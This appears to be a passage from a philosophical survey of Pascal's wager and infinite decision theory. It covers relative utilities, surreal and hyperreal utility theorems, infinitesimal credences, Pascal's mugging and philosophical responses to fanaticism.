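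In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson still find it unclear whether a defender of the wager can answer the coin-toss objection while holding that salvation is the best possible thing. They report several proposals for relaxing that claim about salvation. Michael Rota suggests that human beings, given their nature, may have no good open to them greater than salvation, although greater goods are conceivable. Jackson and Rogers would give up the claim that salvation is the best possible thing, because they find it much less plausible than the claim that a 0.9 chance of an infinite good is better than a 0.1 chance. Hájek and Jackson reply that such proposals depart from Pascal's view, but Chen and Rubio say that Hájek no longer seems to accept the reading of Pascal on which the dilemma rests.

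### Bartha's relative utilities

Bartha agrees with Hájek's reading of Pascal. He thinks it is unfaithful to Pascal to say only that no available outcome is better than salvation, while the utility scale continues above it. He solves this by recording only how outcomes compare, instead of giving salvation a utility of its own.

The relative utility U(A, B; Z) measures A against B from a base-point Z, which is an outcome no better than either. With ordinary utilities u, it is the ratio

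(u(A) − u(Z)) / (u(B) − u(Z)).

If Z, A and B are worth 0, 5 and 10, the relative utility of A to B is ½. Bartha's general definition uses preferences instead of numbers. If A is worse than B, the relative utility of A to B is the chance of B at which a gamble between B and Z changes from being worse than A to being better. If A is better than B, it is the reciprocal of the relative utility of B to A, with 1/0 counted as ∞. Salvation is therefore infinite relative to an earthly good when every positive chance of salvation, with Z otherwise, is at least as good as that earthly good, a condition that involves no infinite quantity.

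Bartha proves that the relative utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the relative utilities of its outcomes. The proof uses versions of the usual axioms without Continuity. In the wager, salvation has a relative utility of 1 to itself, and every earthly outcome has a relative utility of 0 to salvation. An outright wager thus scores p and a mixed strategy scores pq. Suppose that p is 0.001, that wagering against God is worth 10 if there is no God and 0 if there is one, and that the base-point is also worth 0:

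| Strategy | Relative to salvation | Relative to a secular life without God |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | 0.001 | ∞ |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.0005 | ∞ |
| Wager against God | 0 | 0.999 |

Bartha's rule is to maximise expected utility relative to the best outcome, so the choice depends on the first column of numbers, where the coin toss ranks below the outright wager. Earthly goods are all worth nothing in this column, as they are under the 1-and-0 utilities behind Theorem 9. In the second column, earthly goods differ in value, but the outright wager and the coin toss do not.

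Because the underlying preferences keep these differences, they still satisfy Independence. A gamble with a half chance of salvation and 1,000,000 otherwise has a relative utility of 1 compared with a gamble with the same chance of salvation and 0 otherwise. In S, a person is indifferent between options with equal utilities. For Bartha, a relative utility of 1 means only that the difference is too small to justify any real-valued risk of falling back to Z, so the person can still prefer the first gamble. His test can therefore leave several options tied when one is better, but in Pascal's wager it selects only outright wagering.

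Bartha claims that relative utilities also satisfy reflexivity under addition, since salvation is already ∞ relative to any earthly good and ∞ + 1 is no larger. This is weaker than what S provides. If "salvation and an apple" were a possible outcome, a person could strictly prefer it to salvation alone even though its utility relative to salvation was still 1. Bartha's framework allows salvation to be the best outcome, but so does a hyperreal utility function that assigns nothing a value above ω. His framework has an advantage over the hyperreals here only if we reject Chen and Rubio's view that unused numbers are harmless.

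Relative utilities do help to describe ranks in heaven. If an earthly base-point is worth 0 and a lower rank is worth ω, then a higher rank worth ω + 1 has a utility of 1 relative to the lower rank, so no real-valued risk of missing heaven is worth taking for it. If the higher rank is worth 2ω, its relative utility is 2, and any chance of it above one half is better than the certainty of the lower rank. If it is worth ω², its relative utility is ∞, and every positive real chance of it is better. Bartha thinks 1 is the most reasonable relative utility between two grades of salvation, but treats this as a matter of taste.

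### A theorem for the surreal numbers

Chen and Rubio accept that a finite good can improve an infinite one. They compare three gambles, each with a half chance of an infinite reward, that differ in what the other half pays:

| Other half pays | Value with ∞ | Value in S | Value with ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | ∞ | ½I | ½ω + 5,000 |
| 0 | ∞ | ½I | ½ω |
| −10,000 | ∞ | ½I | ½ω − 5,000 |

The first gamble is never worse than the second and sometimes better, and the same is true of the second compared with the third. Only the last column ranks the gambles in that order.

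Chen and Rubio use the surreal numbers, which Conway built in stages. Each new number lies above every number in one set of earlier numbers and below every number in another. Both sets are empty for the first number, 0. The number 1 comes later, with 0 below it, and ω eventually follows, with 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on below it and nothing above. Like the hyperreals, the surreals include all the real numbers and allow the usual arithmetic.

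Herzberg had found it unclear how to prove a von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for these numbers. Chen and Rubio prove one from Completeness, Transitivity, Independence for surreal mixing probabilities, and a new continuity axiom. If y ranks between x and z, the axiom requires that some mixture of x and z, with a surreal probability, be exactly as good as y.

The short proof defines a lottery's utility as the probability p for which the lottery is worth the same as a gamble that gives the best lottery with probability p and the worst otherwise. Independence ensures that only one value of p works. If salvation is the best outcome and an earthly good is worth the same as such a gamble with a 1/ω chance of salvation, salvation has utility 1 and the earthly good has utility 1/ω. Multiplying by ω gives the more familiar values ω and 1.

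Herzberg's Infinitesimal Continuity requires only that some mixtures be worse than y and others better. Proving that some mixture is exactly as good as y takes a least upper bound, which bounded internal sets of hyperreals have but other sets of hyperreals or surreals may lack. Herzberg therefore requires the preference to be internal in order to derive such a mixture, while Chen and Rubio assume that one exists.

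For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, the two assumptions are equivalent when the chances are hyperreal. Chen and Rubio's proof uses only ordinary arithmetic, so it also works for the hyperreals without the transfer principle. If every balancing point exists, each outcome has a hyperreal utility. A formula comparing two weighted sums then expresses the preference, so the preference is standard-definable and therefore internal. Conversely, a preference that meets Herzberg's conditions has hyperreal utilities, and the ratio of two utility differences gives the balancing point.

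Chen and Rubio's axiom is easier to interpret because it describes a choice a person could consider. It also makes clear that both theorems exclude anyone who would accept no earthly payment for even the smallest infinitesimal reduction in the chance of salvation. Chen and Rubio acknowledge this exclusion as a limitation of their theory.

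## Tiny probabilities, fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

If salvation is infinitely valuable, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite loss. Many people take this implication, known as fanaticism, as a sign that the calculation has gone wrong. Herzberg does not discuss fanaticism in either paper, but both of his theories lead to it when salvation has infinite utility and the chance of it is not infinitesimal.

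### Finite and infinite goods

Hájek and Jackson define fanaticism as the claim that, for any finite good x and any probability p above zero, there is some finite good y such that a chance p of y is better than x for certain. In their example, x is saving 1,000 lives and p is one in 10,000. If y is saving a billion lives, the gamble saves 100,000 lives on average.

In this definition, y can grow as p shrinks. Incommensurability, the axiom in Herzberg's 2009 note, is a stronger claim about infinite goods because it requires a single good, such as salvation, to be preferred at every positive probability.

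A person can satisfy Incommensurability without being a fanatic about finite goods. If no earthly good is worth more than 100 to them, they will never give up a good worth 1 for a one-in-a-million chance of another earthly good. But a fanatic about finite goods who prefers salvation to all of them has to accept the axiom. Suppose they must choose between a certain good worth 10 and a one-in-a-billion chance of salvation. Some finite reward is worth 10¹¹ to them, so a one-in-a-billion chance of it is worth 100, which is more than the certain good. They prefer salvation to that reward, so by Independence the same chance of salvation is better still. Incommensurability is therefore an extra assumption only for people whose earthly utilities have an upper limit.

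### The break-even probability

In the earlier example, salvation is worth ω, pointless devotion is worth −10 and wagering against God is worth 0. If someone's credence (degree of belief) that God exists is p, the expected utility of wagering for God is pω − 10(1 − p). This is positive when p is greater than 10/(ω + 10), which is infinitesimal.

| Credence in God | Worth of wagering for God | Better choice |
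|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ω − 10, which is infinite | for God |
| 20/ω | 10 + 200/ω | for God |
| 10/(ω + 10) | 0 | equal |
| 1/ω | −9 + 10/ω | against God |

If salvation were worth only a million, the break-even credence would be one in 100,001. Hájek and Jackson point out that a large enough finite reward can still persuade everyone an infinite one would. Pascal's potential audience is finite, so one of its members has the smallest positive credence in God. If that credence is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a reward of 10¹⁰¹ is enough to persuade everyone with a positive credence.

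In *Do Infinitesimal Probabilities Neutralize the Infinite Utility in Pascal's Wager?*, the philosopher Sylvia Wenmackers (2018) argues that an infinitesimal credence can neutralise the infinite utility of salvation if it is small enough. She also argues that a decision theory for this case should allow infinite utilities and infinitesimal probabilities to be combined, which hyperreal theory does. In the example, where pointless devotion loses 10 units of utility, a credence of 1/ω is small enough when salvation is worth ω, but not when it is worth ω². If pointless devotion loses only 0.5 units, wagering is the better choice even when the credence is 1/ω and salvation is worth ω.

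Pascal considered "an infinity of chances, of which one only would be for you", but he excluded such odds from the wager. It isn't obvious what having an infinitesimal credence would involve, but Chen and Rubio describe two people whose choices would reveal one. Rene accepts a free ticket in a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets and a $10 prize, but would not pay anything for it. Blaise has a ticket for salvation that he would not sell at any price. After seeing a great deal of evidence that it is a fake, he would sell it but not give it away.

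Blaise's change of mind is harder to explain than Rene's choice. By Bayes' theorem, evidence multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the ratio of the evidence's probability if the hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false. If the odds and the ratio are both positive real numbers, so are the new odds. Ordinary evidence can therefore make Blaise's credence arbitrarily small, but never infinitesimal. Likewise, no ordinary evidence for God could persuade someone who started with an infinitesimal credence.

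The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a different argument for infinitesimal credence, which is that there are infinitely many possible gods. This requires an infinitesimal credence in each god only if the gods are equally probable. Credences of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on give every god in an infinite list a positive real probability and leave 1/2 for there being no god.

### Bribes and bigger infinities

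In Chen and Rubio's example, Theresa is choosing between two gods, Odin and Ra, who each offer an afterlife of infinite utility ω. Her credence is 0.6 in Odin and 0.4 in Ra, so following Odin is worth 0.2ω more. No sum of money could persuade her to follow Ra, even if every extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last. If each afterlife were worth only a million, any payment worth more than 200,000 would persuade her.

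Finite utilities might explain her refusal if extra money is worth less and less to her. If she also refuses every bribe when Odin is only one-in-a-billion more probable than Ra, all the money in the world must be worth at most a billionth as much to her as salvation. But if she refuses however small the positive real difference in credence, money must be worth less than every positive real fraction of salvation, which is impossible if both have positive real utilities.

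Differences in probability that are infinitesimal and small enough are the exception. If Odin is more probable by 5/ω, following him is worth only 5 more, so a payment worth 6 would change her mind. But a difference of 1/√ω, though also infinitesimal, is worth √ω, which is more than any sum of money.

Theresa can be bribed with a larger infinite good, though not with money. In Corollary 3 of Herzberg's note, the second infinite good is worth I². A chance p of getting it is worth pI², which is greater than I whenever p is greater than 1/I. Someone certain of a salvation worth I should therefore exchange it for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of I² and nothing otherwise. Fanaticism applies to choices between two infinite goods as well as between an infinite good and a finite one.

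Chen and Rubio give a less extreme case, in which Zeus and Athena each offer ω² to good followers and ω to bad ones, and impose −ω on everyone else. A person gives Zeus a credence of 0.6, but mostly expects to be a bad follower of his:

| God | Exists, and the person would follow well | Exists, and the person would follow badly | Worth of following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1ω² + 0.1ω |
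| Athena | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3ω² − 0.5ω |

Following Athena is better, although Zeus is more likely to exist.

### Many gods

Chen and Rubio take up the many-gods objection, which Herzberg sets aside. In their example, Zeus rewards only his own followers, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards only atheists:

| Choice | Zeus exists | Athena exists | Apollo exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
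| Follow Zeus | ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Follow Athena or Apollo | −ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Be an atheist | −ω | ω | ω | 100 |

With the symbol ∞, the expected utilities would involve ∞ − ∞, which has no defined value. Hyperreal and surreal numbers both give definite answers. Chen and Rubio calculate them for two sets of credences, listed here in the order of the columns above:

| Choice | Credences 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | Credences 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 |
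|---|---|---|
| Follow Zeus | 0.7ω + 10 | 0.1ω + 50 |
| Follow Athena or Apollo | −0.3ω + 10 | −0.1ω + 50 |
| Be an atheist | −0.1ω + 10 | 0.3ω + 50 |

Following Zeus is best under one set of credences, and atheism is best under the other. Chen and Rubio conclude that the wager does not remove the need to weigh the evidence, since the right choice depends on how probable each possibility is.

They attribute the second result to the high credence in there being no god, but that credence makes no difference. The expected utility of following Zeus exceeds that of atheism by 2ω(z − a), where z and a are the credences in Zeus and Apollo. Atheism is better in the second case because Apollo is more probable than Zeus. Someone who is 97% confident that there is no god, with credences of 0.02 in Zeus and 0.01 in Apollo, should still follow Zeus. Evidence about which god exists therefore matters, but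 evidence that none exists matters only if it changes which of the two is more probable or makes the difference between their probabilities infinitesimal.

### Pascal's mugging

Fanaticism does not require infinite rewards. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people by magic unless he gets it. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. Even 3^^^3, which has one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high.

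Yudkowsky was concerned with Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that gives lower probability to hypotheses that need longer computer programs to describe them. A short program can describe a huge number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. He worried that an AI reasoning this way would let improbable threats with enormous stakes override everything else.

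In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) replaced the threat with a promise. His mugger gets Pascal to state his credence that the mugger would keep any promise, however generous, and Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected net gain is 99 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Suppose that a mugger demands something worth 5 and promises a reward worth 10³⁰, and that the victim's credence in the promise is 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain from paying is

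10³⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ − 5 = 10¹⁰ − 5.

For finite rewards and real credences, hyperreal theory gives the same answer as ordinary expected utility theory, because hyperreal arithmetic agrees with ordinary arithmetic on real numbers. So it neither creates nor removes the problem in these cases.

The victim can resist by becoming more sceptical as the promises become larger. If a promise of 10³⁰ lowers their credence to 10⁻³⁰, paying brings an expected reward of only 1, so they should refuse. This defence fails against a promise of ω, because paying is better at any credence above 5/ω, and every positive real credence is above 5/ω. The mugger no longer needs to know the victim's credence before naming a reward.

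An infinitesimal credence would protect the victim from every finite promise, since 10³⁰/ω is less than 5. But then, by the argument from Bayes' theorem, no ordinary evidence could convince them that a mugger was honest. A mugger could also offer ω² to someone whose credence was 1/ω.

Hájek and Jackson report another reply, from Hiller and Hansen, that for each mugger there could be another who offers a similar reward for refusing. If the two muggers are exactly equally credible, the rewards cancel. If the rewards are infinite and one mugger is more credible by even 10⁻³⁰, that difference determines the choice, as it does between Zeus and Apollo.

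### Ord's hyperreal sums

Herzberg's theorem for finitely many outcomes treats salvation as a single outcome and derives its utility from a person's preferences. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) instead calculates infinite values by adding up infinitely many finite parts. He treats the sequence of running totals as a hyperreal number. For 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., the totals are 1, 2, 3, ..., so the sum is ω, while 2 + 2 + 2 + ... sums to 2ω.

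On Ord's method, heaven is worth ω if it is an endless series of days worth 1 each, and ω − 1 if it starts a day late. Ord acknowledges that the method does not show what value to give an indivisible infinite good. If salvation is a single good, such as union with God, its value has to be set another way, as it is in Herzberg's theorem.

Ord's method also applies to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, which Herzberg's theorem does not cover. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and wins 2ⁿ if this happens on toss n. The chance of winning 2ⁿ is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value. The total depends on how one arranges the sum:

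| Arrangement | Sum | Value |
|---|---|---|
| By number of tosses | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + ... | ω |
| By size of prize (1, 2, 3, 4, ...) | 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + ... | log₂(ω), rounded down |

Ord arranges the sum by size of prize, which gives the gamble an infinite value but makes it worse than any positive real probability of ω, even 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Arranging the sum by number of tosses instead makes the gamble better than a 50% chance of ω. The arrangement can therefore change which option a person should choose.

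Another awkward consequence of arranging by prize is that doubling every prize doesn't exactly double the gamble's value. Each prize now contributes 2, but the smallest is 4 instead of 2, so the value is 2 less than double the original. Ord suggests adding up the contributions by probability instead, from the worst outcome to the best, which would make the value double exactly.

Ord also admits that he has no principled reason for stopping the sums at ω. Stopping at ω/2 would include every finite term too. The choice does not affect whether one endless series of equally good days is better than another, but it does affect how much an infinitesimal chance is worth. A 1/ω chance of heaven is worth 1 if the sum stops at ω and 1/2 if it stops at ω/2. One of his suggestions is that ω could be a conventional unit, like the platinum rod that once defined the metre.

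Ord says that his theory is fanatical. He doubts that the solution lies in the treatment of infinity, since similar problems arise with large finite rewards.

### Responses to fanaticism

One response is to put a finite upper limit on utility. If no outcome has a utility above one million, a promise with a credence of 10⁻²⁰ adds at most 10⁻¹⁴ to expected utility, and the victim keeps the money. The limit has to be a real number, since a hyperreal utility function with an infinite maximum ω is still fanatical.

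A limit also affects ordinary choices. Someone who already has 999,999 units of utility can gain at most 1 more. They should refuse any improvement, however large, that brings an extra one-in-100,000 risk of losing everything, because that risk lowers their expected utility by about 10. If the limit applies to the total value of the world, the value of saving a life today also depends on how many good lives there were in the distant past. Wilkinson (2020) argues in *In defense of fanaticism* that avoiding fanaticism makes rankings depend on remote events, including events in ancient Egypt.

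Another response is to ignore sufficiently small probabilities. Hájek and Jackson cite Nicholas Smith, who holds that every lottery has some positive threshold below which a rational person need not consider an outcome. This blocks the mugger's argument, but it does not help people who think God's existence is improbable but not negligibly so. It also lets a person ignore every ticket in a lottery of 10²⁰ tickets if each ticket's chance is below the threshold, even though one is certain to win.

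Ignoring small chances conflicts with Independence as well. Salvation is better than nothing, so Independence requires preferring a 10⁻²⁰ chance of salvation to a 10⁻²⁰ chance of nothing when the gambles are otherwise the same. Someone who ignores such chances treats the two gambles as equal, so they cannot use Herzberg's theorems to justify maximising expected utility. Hájek and Jackson also report Kosonen's argument that ignoring small chances exposes a person to a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

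Some philosophers accept fanaticism because the alternatives seem worse. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Suppose you start with a certain reward and make a series of trades, each of which makes the reward 1,000 times larger and multiplies the chance of getting it by 0.999. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after about 46,000 of them, the chance of getting the reward is only about 10⁻²⁰. On a reckless theory, this final gamble is still better than the original reward. On a timid theory, at least one of the trades is not worth making, even though the gain is huge and the extra risk tiny. On a non-transitive theory, every trade is an improvement, but the final gamble is not better than the original reward. Herzberg's theorems require Transitivity, and giving salvation an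 infinite utility makes the resulting theory reckless.

*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) shows that a general rejection of fanaticism conflicts with three plausible principles: preferences should not be cyclic, they should satisfy a minimal dominance principle, and every outcome could be better or worse. On Hájek's reading, Pascal would deny that salvation could be better. Tarsney notes that a positive argument for even a weak form of fanaticism needs considerably stronger assumptions.

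Accepting fanaticism also causes practical problems. Riley Harris's *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper describes a choice between two charities. One distributes mosquito nets, and a donation of £1,500 will probably save a life. The other hopes to simulate brains so that valuable life can continue indefinitely, which is probably physically impossible. If the possible benefit is large enough, a fanatic thinks it is better to donate to brain simulation.

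Ord himself suggests keeping the ranking but limiting what morality demands. Giving to the brain-simulation project might be better, and praiseworthy, but buying mosquito nets would still be permissible. The drawback is that people may sometimes knowingly choose the worse option.

This could excuse someone who refuses Yudkowsky's mugger, because the lives at stake belong to other people. It helps less against Bostrom's mugger or Pascal's wager, where the person choosing gets the reward. A limit on moral sacrifice does not explain why it would be rational to turn down a better prospect for oneself. One could say that rationality requires only a good enough choice, not the best one. Hájek and Jackson reply that a finite reward is not even close to the infinite expected utility of wagering for God.
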